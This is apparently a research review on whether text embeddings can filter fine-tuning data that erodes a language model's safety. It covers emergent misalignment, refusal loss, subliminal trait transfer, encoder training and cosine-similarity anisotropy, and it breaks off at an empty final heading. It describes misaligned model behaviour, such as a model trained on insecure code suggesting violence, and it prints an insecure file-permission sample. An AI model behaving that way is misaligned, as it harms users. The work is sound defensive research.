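# Do text embeddings capture the properties of data that make fine-tuning misalign a model?

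## What does it mean for an embedding to capture what misaligns a model?

Fine-tuning trains an existing language model further on a smaller dataset, usually to fit it to one job, such as answering customers' questions or writing code in a company's house style. The model has normally already gone through alignment training, which makes it helpful and honest and gets it to refuse dangerous requests. Fine-tuning can undo part of that work, not only when the new data are openly harmful, but also when they are narrow, such as data containing only computer code, or look harmless to a reader. Developers would like to find the damaging examples before training on them.

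Developers can use text embeddings to screen fine-tuning data for examples that would misalign a model, and doing so takes little compute. A text embedding is a vector, or list of numbers, that a separate program called an encoder assigns to a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. A developer who already has some examples known to misalign models can embed a new dataset and remove the examples whose vectors are close to those of the known bad ones. This defence works only if the vectors capture whatever separates a damaging example from a harmless one. Whether they do depends on what "misalign", "embedding" and "capture" mean, because people use each word in several ways.

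### Fine-tuning, embeddings and the filter

In supervised fine-tuning, each training example is a short conversation with a response for the model to imitate. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write the i-th example as a system prompt sᵢ (standing instructions), a user message uᵢ and a target response aᵢ. If θ stands for the weights of the aligned model, training looks for the change Δθ that minimises

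Σᵢ −log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ),

where p is the probability that the changed model gives to the target response after that prompt. So training makes the target responses more likely. The sum has no term for safety or values, and whatever happens to those is a side effect.

The encoder plays no part in this training. Its developers trained it earlier, typically on pairs of texts, pulling the vectors of related texts together and pushing those of unrelated texts apart. The pairs determine which texts count as related. A typical pair is a question and the passage that answers it, not two training examples that have the same effect on a model's values. Encoders often generalise poorly beyond the kinds of similarity in their training data, as *Understanding the Influence of Synthetic Data for Text Embedders* (2025) points out.

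The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖).

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Unrelated texts often score well above 0 because embedding vectors tend to cluster around a few shared directions (anisotropy). Many filters use the distance 1 − cos(a, b) instead. An embedding-based filter takes five steps.

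1. Embed every training example. The developer has to decide whether to embed the prompt, the response or both.
2. Choose reference examples that stand for the harm.
3. Score each training example by its similarity to the references.
4. Remove the fraction with the worst scores.
5. Fine-tune on the rest and test the resulting model.

The second and third steps can be done in different ways. *What is in Your Safe Data?* (He, Xia and Henderson, 2024) used vectors from the model itself and needed only ten harmful question-and-answer pairs as references, all about illegal activities. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) used 43,469 unsafe responses. Each example can then be scored by its distance to the nearest reference. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2026) scores harmless samples this way against harmful ones,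 for models that take speech as input. The other option is to compare each example with the centroid, the average of all the reference vectors. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (2025) describes a filter of this type with a similarity threshold, though its aim is to keep the examples that resemble the references. Using a centroid takes less computation and is less sensitive to one odd reference, but if the references are varied, their average may not be close to any of them.

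A cut of 20% has become something of a convention for the fourth step. *DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) adopts it from earlier work, and Reddy and colleagues use it too.

### Three outcomes

Safety degradation means that a model becomes less likely to refuse harmful requests. Qi and colleagues give the example of someone who fine-tunes a chatbot to teach high-school students and trusts the original model's safeguards, but the chatbot ends up producing harmful material unrelated to its lessons. This can happen even when the training data contains nothing harmful.

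Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour on unrelated prompts after fine-tuning on a narrow dataset. The best-known example is a model trained only on insecure code that then suggests violence as a way to make quick money. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) sets two strict conditions. The prompt and the bad content must both fall outside the domain of the training data, so a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice that gives more bad medical advice does not count. There must also be a real change in behaviour, which excludes a model that has simply become incompetent.

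In subliminal learning, one model passes a trait to another through generated data whose content is unrelated to the trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard set-up. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and have it continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They delete every answer that contains anything besides such numbers, fine-tune a "student" model on the rest, and ask the student for its favourite animal. Subliminal learning is defined by how the trait is passed on, so the trait can be as harmless as a love of cats, or it can be misalignment.

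A model can show one of these outcomes without the others. For example, a model that helps with any crime on request, but never brings one up, has lost its refusals without being emergently misaligned. An encoder would also have to detect very different things in the data behind each outcome. Insecure code contains a flaw that a competent programmer could find. Harmless data that weaken refusals have no such flaw, though they may share some pattern of style or format. A human reader would find nothing wrong in the number sequences. Evidence that an embedding filter works on one of these kinds of data is therefore weak evidence about the other two.

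### Three vectors for the same example

Researchers turn a training example into a vector in at least three ways, and they call all three "embeddings" at times.

An outside encoder computes its vector from the text alone. Many recent encoders are adapted language models, but an outside encoder stays fixed and is not the model the developer is about to fine-tune. Roh and colleagues, for instance, transcribe their audio and pass the transcripts to a small sentence encoder.

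Activations are the internal values that the model to be fine-tuned computes at a given layer and token. He and colleagues take the final hidden state at the last token of the response. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, take activations from a middle layer, average them over the training prompts, and measure how far a test question lies from that average. The choice of token matters because a standard language model processes text from left to right, so its activations at the last token of the prompt cannot depend on the response that follows.

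The gradient records how the model's weights would have to move to make the target response more likely. Write ℓ(z) for the training loss on an example z, the −log p of the formula above, and ∇ℓ(z) for its gradient with respect to the weights. After one small training step on z with learning rate η, the loss on some other example z′ falls by approximately

η ∇ℓ(z) · ∇ℓ(z′).

If z′ is a harmful answer, a large positive product means that a single training step on z makes that answer more likely, at least to a first approximation. He and colleagues compare gradients for this reason. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) uses gradients with more than 26 million numbers per example for just one layer of a 32-billion-parameter model. Reddy and colleagues compress each layer's part of the gradient to 64 numbers and call the result a gradient embedding.

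Only the vector from the outside encoder is a text embedding in the sense of the question. *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior* (Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction. It uses "data-similarity" for measures built purely from the data, and "data-influence" for the change in a model's response when someone removes a document and retrains the model. The paper's own similarity measure counts matching words, but text embeddings also belong with data-similarity because they are the same whichever model the developer trains. If a dataset damages one model but not another, its text embeddings are identical in both cases.

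### Three meanings of "capture"

In the weakest sense, an embedding captures a property if a trained classifier, called a probe, can recover that property from the vector. Researchers take vectors with known labels, here "from a misaligning dataset" and "from a harmless one", train the probe on some of them and test it on the rest. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews the problems with this method. The probe may memorise its training data, so a careful experimenter also trains one on shuffled labels and reports the difference in accuracy. *Excess Separability* (2026) notes that a powerful enough probe can recover anything computable from the input, so its accuracy is uninformative without a baseline. The paper adds that when a linear probe fails, the property may still be present in a form that no linear probe can recover.

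Misaligning data poses a further problem for probes because the labels belong to whole datasets. A probe can therefore score highly by detecting any quirk that marks an example's source, such as its length or formatting. The remedy is a matched control, a dataset that closely resembles the misaligning one in topic and wording but does not misalign the model. Belinkov also stresses that a model need not use the information a probe finds in it. This concern is stronger for text embeddings, because the model being fine-tuned never receives the encoder's vector.

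In a stronger sense, an embedding captures the property if the distances between vectors reflect it. The filter relies on this because it has no trained classifier and uses only similarity to references. Researchers often evaluate such a score by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen bad example scores higher than a randomly chosen good one, where 0.5 is chance.

A probe can recover a property perfectly from embeddings even when the property barely affects the distances between them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an encoder produces vectors of length 1 in which one coordinate represents security, at +0.05 for insecure code and −0.05 for secure code, and the others describe topic and form. A probe that uses the sign of the security coordinate classifies every program correctly. But an insecure program and a secure twin that matches it in every other coordinate have a cosine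 similarity of 1 − 2 × 0.05² = 0.995. Two insecure programs on different topics, whose other coordinates contribute 0.6 to the dot product, have a similarity of only 0.6025. The insecure program is therefore closer to its secure twin than to the other insecure program. Cosine similarity gives the security coordinate no special weight, whereas a probe learns to rely on it.

In the strongest sense, which is the one a developer cares about, an embedding captures what misaligns a model if removing examples based on their vectors prevents the harm. This can fail even when the distances rank examples correctly. Suppose 3,000 of 10,000 examples are harmful and the filter ranks all of them above the harmless ones. Removing the top 20% still leaves 1,000 harmful examples, which may well be enough to misalign the model. The references may also represent only one source of harm when the dataset contains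 two. And because the harm an example does depends on the other examples in the training set, the only direct test is to train a model on the filtered set and check whether it is misaligned.

A filter can also prevent misalignment when its embeddings don't capture what causes it. For example, a filter that discards all code will stop insecure code from misaligning a model, and its embeddings only need to encode the topic of each text. But this filter also discards all the secure code. It is therefore hard to interpret a claim that a filter prevents misalignment without knowing what else it removed.

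### Two file permissions

Giordani gives an example from the insecure-code dataset. A user asks for a Python function that copies a file under a new name. The response's code copies the file and then, unasked, sets the copy's permissions to 777. On Unix-like systems, the three digits apply to the file's owner, the group of users assigned to the file and everybody else, and each digit is a sum of 4 for reading, 2 for writing and 1 for executing. So 777 lets every user of the machine read, alter and run the copy. A twin of this example could have the same prompt and the same code, except that the last line would be `os.chmod(destination, 0o600)` where the original, in current Python notation, has `os.chmod(destination, 0o777)`. With 600, only the owner can read or change the file.

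A classifier can't recover the difference from text embeddings of the prompts alone, because the two vectors are identical. If the developer embeds the responses as well, the vectors quite possibly retain a trace of the digits, and a probe trained on many such pairs could learn to find it. But that probe would be detecting the digits 777. A probe for insecurity in general would also have to flag the other insecure example that Giordani prints, a web form for user profiles that contains no file permission.

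The twins share their prompt, their libraries, their function and nearly every character, so an encoder trained on meaning would probably give them nearly identical embeddings. Both would then score high against references made of insecure file-handling code and low against references such as a model's remarks about ruling over humans. To remove one and keep the other, a threshold would have to fall in the tiny gap between their scores.

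Activations and gradients, the other two kinds of vector, represent the twins differently than a text embedding does. Activations at the last token of the prompt are identical for both twins, while activations at the end of the response can differ. In the gradient, the digits may count for more than their share of the text, because tokens that the model already predicts with near certainty contribute almost nothing, while tokens it would not have written contribute a lot. An aligned model asked for a plain file copy might well give 777 a lower probability than the other twin's digits. Experiments would have to show whether this helps in practice.

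Removing the unsafe twin probably wouldn't prevent the harm, since a single file permission is unlikely to misalign a model. The published dataset has 6,000 insecure examples, and a filter that caught every 777 would still leave the web form and all the other flaws. A filter that removed both twins and everything that looks like them might protect the model, but it would also leave the developer with no examples of how to copy a file safely.

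## What does a text embedding record about a training example?

Whether the two file-copying programs get nearly the same vector depends on how developers trained the encoder, above all on which texts they paired. Most leading encoders now start as language models. In *Qwen3 Embedding*, for example, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) converted Alibaba's Qwen3 models with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters into encoders whose vectors have 1,024, 2,560 and 4,096 numbers, respectively.

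### How developers train an encoder

A language model computes a separate vector for each token, and an encoder must reduce these to a single vector, a step called pooling. Zhang and colleagues append an end-of-text marker and take the last layer's vector at that position. In a model that processes text from left to right, only that position's vector can reflect the whole text. *CardioEmbed* (2025), which describes a cardiology encoder built on theirs, lists two alternatives, averaging the vectors of all tokens (mean pooling) and using the vector of a special classification token.

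Developers then train the encoder with a contrastive loss. *GRACE* (2025) gives the plain form, known as InfoNCE:

L = −log [ exp(s(q, d⁺)/τ) / ( exp(s(q, d⁺)/τ) + Σⱼ exp(s(q, dⱼ⁻)/τ) ) ].

Here q is a query, such as a question, d⁺ is a text that belongs with it (the positive), and each dⱼ⁻ is a text that doesn't (a negative). The function s is the cosine similarity of two texts' vectors. The temperature τ is a small positive number that sets how much a difference in similarity counts. *Giga-Embeddings* (2026) uses 0.02, so a positive whose similarity to the query is 0.1 higher than a negative's gets e⁵, or about 148, times the negative's weight. The loss approaches zero as the gap between the positive's similarity and every negative's grows.

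Most negatives don't have to be collected separately, because the positives of other queries in the same training batch can be used as negatives. Zhang and colleagues also contrast queries with other queries and documents with other documents. They exclude any negative whose similarity exceeds the positive's by more than 0.1, since it is probably an unlabelled match.

Random texts are easy to tell from the right answer, so developers add hard negatives, which are wrong texts that closely resemble the query. *Nemotron ColEmbed V2* (2026), which describes encoders for page images, finds them with an existing encoder and keeps only those whose similarity to the query is below 95% of the right answer's. A rule like this would often exclude the comparison that a safety filter needs. If the right answer to a query were an insecure program, a secure version of the same program would be about as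 similar to the query, and the rule would discard it as another probable right answer.

The pairs increasingly come from language models. Zhang and colleagues used a language model to write about 150 million pairs for tasks such as search, classification and matching translations. For a second stage of training, they kept about 12 million, all with a cosine similarity above 0.7.

### Why matching pairs weaken style and tone

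In a simplified model, each vector has a content part c and a style part t, and the similarity of two texts is c·c′ + t·t′. The two texts in a positive pair share the same content. If their styles match no more often than those of a random pair, t·t′ varies in the same way for positives and negatives, so it doesn't help tell them apart.

It also does some harm. The loss above can be rewritten as log(1 + Σⱼ exp((sⱼ⁻ − s⁺)/τ)), where s⁺ and sⱼ⁻ are the similarities of the positive and the negatives. This is a convex function of the differences sⱼ⁻ − s⁺, so an increase in a difference raises the loss more than an equal decrease lowers it, and random noise in the differences raises the loss on average. Training can therefore lower the loss by shrinking t. Cosine similarity also scales all vectors to the same length, so a smaller t leaves more of that length for content.

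The argument holds only to the extent that the texts in each pair differ in style. If many positive pairs come from the same author or forum thread, style helps predict the match, so training preserves information about style.

*Semantically Rich, Metrically Affect-Blind* (Moghadasi, 2026) applies similar reasoning to sentiment. The sentences "this film is superb" and "this film is dreadful" share their topic, syntax and register, so an encoder trained on topical pairs should place them close together. Moghadasi offered this explanation after the fact and did not test it by retraining an encoder on different pairs.

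*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) compares by hand the training examples that different kinds of vector place nearest to a test example. A text encoder's neighbours shared keywords and the goal of the task. In one comparison, the neighbours by gradient instead shared an answer format and had no direct relation to the test example. The comparison covers only a handful of examples, but it suggests that if some harmless-looking data weaken refusals through their format, a text encoder would tend to miss that similarity.

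### Negation, stance and sentiment

Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, begins with the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" and a paraphrase that human raters scored at 0.96 out of 1 for similarity. Of nine encoders, eight placed the sentence closer to its own negation than to the paraphrase, and the ninth gave a tie. On a full benchmark of sentence pairs, when raters had judged the two sentences almost unrelated, the first sentence was closer to its own negation than to the second sentence in 99.27% of cases. This is little cause for concern, since a negation keeps the topic. But the negation was also closer in almost 23% of cases when raters had judged the two sentences nearly equivalent.

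Encoders also have trouble distinguishing stances. In *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026) searched for arguments that support or attack a claim, and stated the wanted stance in the query. With Qwen3-Embedding-8B, 39.7% of the results were on the right topic but took the wrong side. A search by topic alone would get the side wrong about half the time if both sides had equally many arguments.

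Moghadasi tested eleven encoders released between 2021 and 2026, measuring both what a probe can recover from their vectors and what the distances between those vectors reflect. On sentences from film reviews, a linear probe told positive from negative with up to 91.3% accuracy, with the best result on Qwen3-Embedding-4B. Yet average cosine similarity was only 0.003 to 0.064 higher between sentences with the same sentiment than between sentences with opposite sentiments. In Qwen3-Embedding-4B, the direction that separates the average positive sentence from the average negative one accounts for only 4.3% of the variance. This direction is a real counterpart of the invented security coordinate in the previous section.

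Moghadasi repeated the measurement for other properties with three of the encoders. These are the results for Harrier-0.6B, which Microsoft released in 2026:

| Property | Probe accuracy above always guessing the commonest label (points) | Similarity margin |
|---|---|---|
| Topic of a news item | +62.9 | 0.043 |
| Subjective or objective | +42.8 | 0.050 |
| Emotion (six kinds) | +35.6 | 0.015 |
| Stance on climate | +10.7 | 0.026 |
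| Sentiment of a tweet | +9.7 | 0.008 |
| Irony | +4.6 | 0.002 |
| Offensiveness | +0.3 | about 0 |
| Hate speech | −1.6 | 0.003 |

The margin for topic is also small, even though these encoders capture topic best. A small margin therefore isn't enough to conclude that distances fail to reflect a property, and Moghadasi acknowledges that the margin's scale depends on each encoder's anisotropy. Ranking is better evidence. Moghadasi ranked film-review sentences by their similarity to a given sentence and scored how well this put sentences with the same sentiment first. Qwen3-Embedding-4B scored 64.3, where a perfect ranking scores 100 and a random one about 50.

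The bottom two rows seem to conflict with *Reflex-Guard* (2026), which trained classifiers on a small encoder's vectors to detect harmful prompts. Logistic regression reached an AUC of 0.984 on test data from the same sources as the training data. The likely reason for the difference is that harmful requests tend to be about harmful subjects, whereas an offensive and an inoffensive tweet can be about the same thing. It is also hard to beat the accuracy of always guessing the most common label if most tweets are inoffensive. Openly harmful training data resemble the prompts in that their subjects also tend to be harmful. Bad medical advice is more like the tweets, because good advice covers the same illnesses.

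### What a classifier can recover

A vector can contain a property that similarity scores fail to reflect. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) trained linear probes on Qwen3-Embedding-8B's vectors for simple sentences and recovered the subject, verb and object almost perfectly, so the vectors record who did what to whom. In image–text encoders, *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) found that adding "not" to a phrase moves its vector by 31% of the vector's length, in a fairly consistent direction. These vectors therefore record negation, even though their similarity scores represent it poorly.

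A developer with labels can make such a property easier to detect with little computation. Moghadasi trained a small network on 4,000 labelled sentences to map an encoder's existing vectors to new ones of 128 numbers, which took seconds on an ordinary processor. With Qwen3-Embedding-4B, the ranking score for sentiment rose from 64.3 to 90.3. The network's only input was the old vector, so that vector must already have contained the information the network used. Cao similarly improved how embeddings represent negation by giving more weight to the coordinates that respond to it.

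The new vectors were worse at nearly everything else. For Harrier-0.6B, the correlation with human judgments of general similarity fell from 82.5 to 42.4 on a scale of 100. That loss could be acceptable in a filter that only has to find one kind of harm. The need for labels is a bigger obstacle, because developers can collect labels only for types of misaligning data that researchers have already discovered.

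### What code does and whether it is safe

Embeddings of code reflect what a program does much better than how secure it is. *GraftyVul* (2026) found that cosine similarity between embeddings of raw code separated programs in the same language that do the same thing from unrelated ones with a score of 0.913. For programs that share a class of vulnerability, the AUC was only 0.624 on a mostly Python dataset. It rose to 0.761 when the encoder instead embedded a summary of each program, written by a language model that had already looked for the vulnerability.

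Matched twins are even harder to tell apart. *Residual Risk Assessment in Benign Code* (2026) reports an average cosine similarity of 0.9988 between vulnerable functions and their harmless counterparts, using CodeBERT. CodeBERT is fairly old, and its developers did not train it to produce meaningful distances. Such models often give unrelated texts high similarities too, so the figure probably overstates the problem for current encoders. The problem still occurs with a newer encoder, jina-embeddings-v4, which *VulCoCo* (2025) uses to search for copies of known vulnerable functions. A patched copy can be just as similar to the known vulnerable function as an unpatched one, so the method also compares each candidate with the fixed version and drops those closer to the fix.

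*When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say* (Melo, Catarino and colleagues, 2026) helps to explain why comparing with the fix is useful. The researchers studied the activations of eight code models, not text embeddings, on C functions before and after a security fix. Linear probes could distinguish one type of weakness from another with a median AUC of 0.877, but could distinguish vulnerable from secure functions with an AUC of 0.648 at best. The researchers then averaged the differences between vulnerable and secure versions to get a single direction. In 87–88% of new pairs, the vulnerable version lay further along it than the secure one. So a fix shifts the vector in a fairly consistent way, but functions differ from one another by much more than that shift. The position of a single function therefore reveals little without its other version for comparison, and a developer who screens a dataset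 normally doesn't have that version.

Poor labels may account for part of the weak result. *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (2026) cites earlier work that found that 20 to 71% of the labels in datasets of this kind are wrong, and that many functions are vulnerable only because of how other code calls them.

No published study seems to have trained a classifier on text embeddings to separate the secure from the insecure code used in emergent-misalignment research, or good advice from bad. Reddy and colleagues come closest, but they use gradients to separate the insecure examples from closely matched secure ones. The results on C functions suggest that a text-embedding classifier would beat chance but fall well short of perfect accuracy. It might do better, since flaws like the 777 permission are probably cruder than those in real software. The experiment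 would be easy and worth running.

### Encoders for style and encoders that take instructions

Developers who want an encoder to preserve style can choose training pairs for that purpose. *Authorship identification under domain shift* (2023), a survey, describes the usual method: two texts by the same author form a positive pair, and texts by different authors are negatives. However, authors tend to return to the same subjects, so an encoder can learn to match topics instead. *StyleDistance* (2024) avoids this by using parallel texts generated by a language model, covering 40 features of style such as formality. Each negative differs from the original text in style but not in content.

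This works well for its purpose. In the survey, StyleDistance scores 85% on a test that matches sentences by attributes such as formality or complexity, and an encoder trained on the writing of 63,184 Reddit users scores 84%. It could help a safety filter only if the style of the training data causes the misalignment. It wouldn't distinguish the two file permissions, which are identical in style.

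Other encoders accept an instruction that names the similarity the user wants. Zhang and colleagues put the instruction in front of the query and leave the documents unchanged. If a developer filtering training data followed this format and used the harmful references as queries, the instruction could change the vectors of the references but not those of the training examples.

In practice, the instructions have a limited effect. Sparacino and colleagues retrieved wrong-side arguments despite an explicit instruction, and deleting the stance word from the query changed its similarity to those arguments by only 0.036 on average. When Moghadasi switched another recent encoder, Jina-v5-small, from its search mode to its classification mode, the ranking score for sentiment rose from 63.2 to 73.8. The small network trained on labels raised it to 85.1. *Your Prompt Should Do More* (2026) tested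 eight encoders and concludes that standard benchmarks may overestimate how well encoders respond to instructions.

Further training can fix a particular failure. Sparacino and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-Embedding-8B on examples of stance and cut the share of its results that took the wrong side from 39.7% to 2%. But on another dataset, the share of results with the right stance and the wrong topic rose from 5.6% to 12.9%, because a single vector has limited room to record both stance and topic.

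### One vector for a whole example

An encoder has to fit everything it records about an example into one vector, however long the example is. Text beyond the encoder's length limit has no effect on the vector. Encoders built on BERT, an older language model, usually accept up to 512 tokens, while the Qwen3 encoders accept about 32,000.

A short harmful passage within the limit can still be diluted. Under mean pooling, ten tokens in a response of 1,000 supply 1% of the average, although they also alter the vectors of the tokens around them. *Diffusion vs. Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) tests whether encoders can find the document containing a hidden passkey. The encoder E5-Mistral succeeded 95.6% of the time with documents of up to 4,096 tokens and 30.0% of the time with longer ones. On a similar test with a hidden fact, its success rates were 68.8% and 14.0%.

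The position of the passage matters as well. *An Empirical Study of Position Bias in Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) found that when OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large embeds a whole text, the vector has a similarity of 0.87 to the vector of the text's beginning, 0.75 to that of its middle and 0.73 to that of its end. Writers often put the gist first, which could explain some of this. But *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models* (2024) inserted irrelevant text into documents and found that it lowered their similarity to the originals by up to 12.3% more at the beginning than at the end. A developer who embeds prompt and response together therefore puts the prompt where text affects the vector more, even though the fine-tuned model learns to imitate the response.

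Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, prove a limit that no amount of training can remove. Take n documents, each with a vector of length 1 in d dimensions. Suppose that for every possible choice of k documents there is some query vector, also of length 1, whose similarity to each of those k exceeds its similarity to any other document by at least 2γ. Then

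C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)ᵈ,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k documents out of n. The proof is short. Queries for two different choices must put at least one pair of documents in opposite orders, and this forces the query vectors to be at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around all the queries therefore don't overlap, yet they all fit inside one ball of radius 1 + γ. Comparing the volumes gives the bound.

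For a filter that removes 2,000 of 10,000 examples, with γ = 0.1, the formula requires about 2,085 dimensions, which is about twice as many as the smallest Qwen3 encoder has and half as many as the largest has. That is the requirement for being able to pick out every possible set of 2,000 examples. A filter only needs to pick out the harmful set, and a few dimensions could be enough for that if the encoder happened to arrange the vectors suitably. The theorem does rule out an encoder of modest size that could isolate every possible harm, given the right reference for each.

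The experiments in the same paper are more worrying for a filter than the theorem. Weller and colleagues wrote 50,000 short descriptions of what various people like, with queries of the form "who likes X?" that each have two correct answers. Leading encoders struggled to get even 20% of the correct answers into their top 100 results. In a version with 46 descriptions, the best encoder put fewer than 60% of the correct answers in its top two. Vectors that the researchers optimised directly for this smaller task solved it in 12 dimensions, so geometry was not the obstacle. Training an encoder on similar examples barely helped. Yet Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model that received all 46 descriptions and 1,000 queries as text, answered every query correctly. It could use the queries when it processed the descriptions, whereas an encoder has to compress each text before anyone has specified what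 to look for.

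## What does cosine similarity between embeddings measure?

Written out coordinate by coordinate, the cosine similarity of two vectors u and v with d coordinates is

cos(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + u_d v_d) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

Cosine similarity divides by the vectors' lengths, so it depends only on their directions. If all vectors have length 1, straight-line distance gives the same ranking, because ‖u − v‖² = 2(1 − cos(u, v)), as Bouhsine (2026) proves in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*.

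Cosine similarity can be misleading for two reasons. It compares directions from the zero point of the space, so if all the vectors lie far from zero on the same side, they all score as similar. It also adds up one product per coordinate, so a coordinate with very large values can determine the score, whatever it represents. Both problems occur in language models.

### Why unrelated texts can look alike

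*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) studied ELMo, BERT and GPT-2, three early language models that give a word a different vector in each sentence. If vectors pointed evenly in all directions, two randomly chosen words would have an average cosine similarity of 0. In GPT-2 the average was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer.

A score therefore means little without this baseline. Suppose the vectors of one word in different sentences have an average similarity of 0.95. If random words average 0, the word's vector hardly changes with context. If they average 0.99, two uses of the word are less alike than two random words. For this reason, Ethayarajh subtracts the baseline from every score.

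Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, split cosine similarity into the contributions of single coordinates. In layers 10 and 11 of XLNet, another language model, one coordinate out of 768 contributed 99% or more of the average similarity between random tokens. A large coordinate that is nearly constant raises all scores by about the same amount and leaves their order mostly intact, but one that also varies a lot can change the order. To test this, the researchers removed the coordinate that contributed most and compared the new scores with the old ones. The new scores explained only 4.6% of the variance in the old ones in layer 11 of BERT, and only 2.8% in the last layer of XLNet, so a single coordinate had largely determined which tokens counted as similar in those layers.

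These dominant coordinates responded strongly to full stops and to the first position in a text. In XLNet and GPT-2, setting them to zero barely changed the model's predictions. Cosine similarity between such vectors can therefore depend mostly on coordinates that have little effect on the model's predictions.

Researchers had attributed anisotropy to rare tokens, because training pushes their vectors in a shared direction. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) tested this in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, using models that read characters or bytes and so have few rare tokens or none. These models were also anisotropic. Speech transformers were too, with an average cosine similarity between random pairs of at least 0.2 in every layer of every model. Most image transformers were anisotropic, but most convolutional image models were not.

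The researchers trace anisotropy to self-attention, the step in which a transformer mixes information between tokens. When they added a shared vector to all the inputs of an untrained transformer block, its attention became sharper, concentrating on fewer tokens. In a BERT model, the vectors that determine attention drifted along shared directions during training while attention sharpened. Training may therefore produce anisotropy because it favours sharp attention. But the evidence from training is a correlation in one model, and at least one image transformer was close to isotropic, so calling anisotropy "inherent" is a little strong.

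### A shared part and a fixed threshold

Suppose each text's vector is the sum of a shared part of length 3, the same for all texts, and an individual part of length 1 at right angles to it. By Pythagoras, each vector has length √10. The dot product of two vectors is 9 + c, where c is the cosine similarity of their individual parts, so

cos = (9 + c) / 10 = 0.9 + 0.1c.

Subtracting the shared part from every vector leaves only the individual parts, and the score becomes c.

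| Individual parts | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Related (c = 0.5) | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| Unrelated | 0.90 | 0.0 |
| Opposite | 0.80 | −1.0 |

Before the subtraction, a filter that removes every training example scoring at least 0.7 against a harmful reference would remove the entire dataset, because no score can be lower than 0.8. The same filter removes only texts closely related to the reference once the shared part is subtracted. If a developer instead chose a threshold of 0.95 to catch related texts, and later subtracts the shared part without changing the threshold, the filter will catch only near-copies.

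The subtraction doesn't change the order of the scores in this example, so a filter that removes the worst 20% would remove the same texts with or without it. The order can change if the individual parts differ in length. A bland text whose individual part has length 0.5 and is unrelated to the reference scores 9 / (√10 × √9.25), or about 0.936. A text with an individual part of length 1 and c = 0.3 scores only 0.93, even though it has something in common with the reference and the bland text doesn't. After the subtraction, the bland text scores 0 and the other text scores 0.3, which is the right order.

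The meaning of a published similarity also depends on the baseline. When all vectors have the same length and b is the score of unrelated texts, a score s corresponds to c = (s − b) / (1 − b). In the previous section, the average similarity between vulnerable functions and their harmless counterparts, measured with CodeBERT, was 0.9988. That would mean c = 0.988 with a baseline of 0.9, as in this example, but only c = 0.7 with a baseline of 0.996.

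### Encoders trained contrastively

The models measured above were not trained to produce comparable vectors. Contrastive training should reduce the problem because it pushes unrelated texts apart. *SimCSE* (2021), which describes an early encoder trained this way, gives an argument for this. Lowering the part of the loss that involves unmatched texts lowers an upper limit on the sum of all pairwise similarities. If those similarities are positive, their sum limits how strongly the vectors can concentrate along any one direction. Since every vector has length 1, reducing their concentration along the dominant direction spreads them more across the others.

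*Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) measured 19 encoders, some trained contrastively and others plain language models. The table shows five of them.

| Encoder | Average similarity of random pairs | Variance in the most variable coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (plain language model) | 0.996 | 41.1% |
| E5-large | 0.696 | 0.2% |
| E5-Mistral-7B | 0.406 | 2.6% |
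| BGE-base | 0.316 | 0.3% |
| all-mpnet-base | 0.016 | 0.3% |

Contrastive training usually spreads the variance well, but the baseline similarity between random texts still varies widely between encoders. Filtering out texts with similarity above 0.5 would remove most random texts with E5-large but hardly any with all-mpnet-base.

Parupudi also tested 18 alternatives to cosine similarity, scoring each by how well its ranking of sentence pairs matched human labels. For the ten encoders with well-spread variance, including E5-large, the best alternative improved the rank correlation by only 0.001 on average. For the nine with concentrated variance, the gain was 0.055. Eight of these nine were plain language models, and the ninth was E5-Mistral-7B. The measures that improved the correlation most limit the influence of a single large coordinate, for instance by comparing the rank order of the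 coordinates instead of their values.

A high baseline and a distorted ranking are therefore separate problems, although researchers have called both anisotropy. Rudman and Eickhoff (2023), in *Stable Anisotropic Regularization*, point out that the average similarity of random pairs mostly reflects how far the mean of the vectors is from zero. Subtracting the mean reduces this average to 0, however the vectors are spread around it. They favour measures based on IsoScore, which is 1 when the variance is equal in all directions and near 0 when one direction has almost all of it.

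The contrastive loss may explain why E5-large has such a high baseline. The loss depends only on differences between similarities, so adding the same amount to every score would leave it unchanged. Scores can't exceed 1, so large differences require low scores for unmatched texts. But at a temperature of 0.02, a match that scores 0.3 above an unmatched text already gets e¹⁵, or about 3 million, times the unmatched text's weight. Pushing unrelated texts further apart would then barely reduce the loss.

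### When cosine similarity is arbitrary

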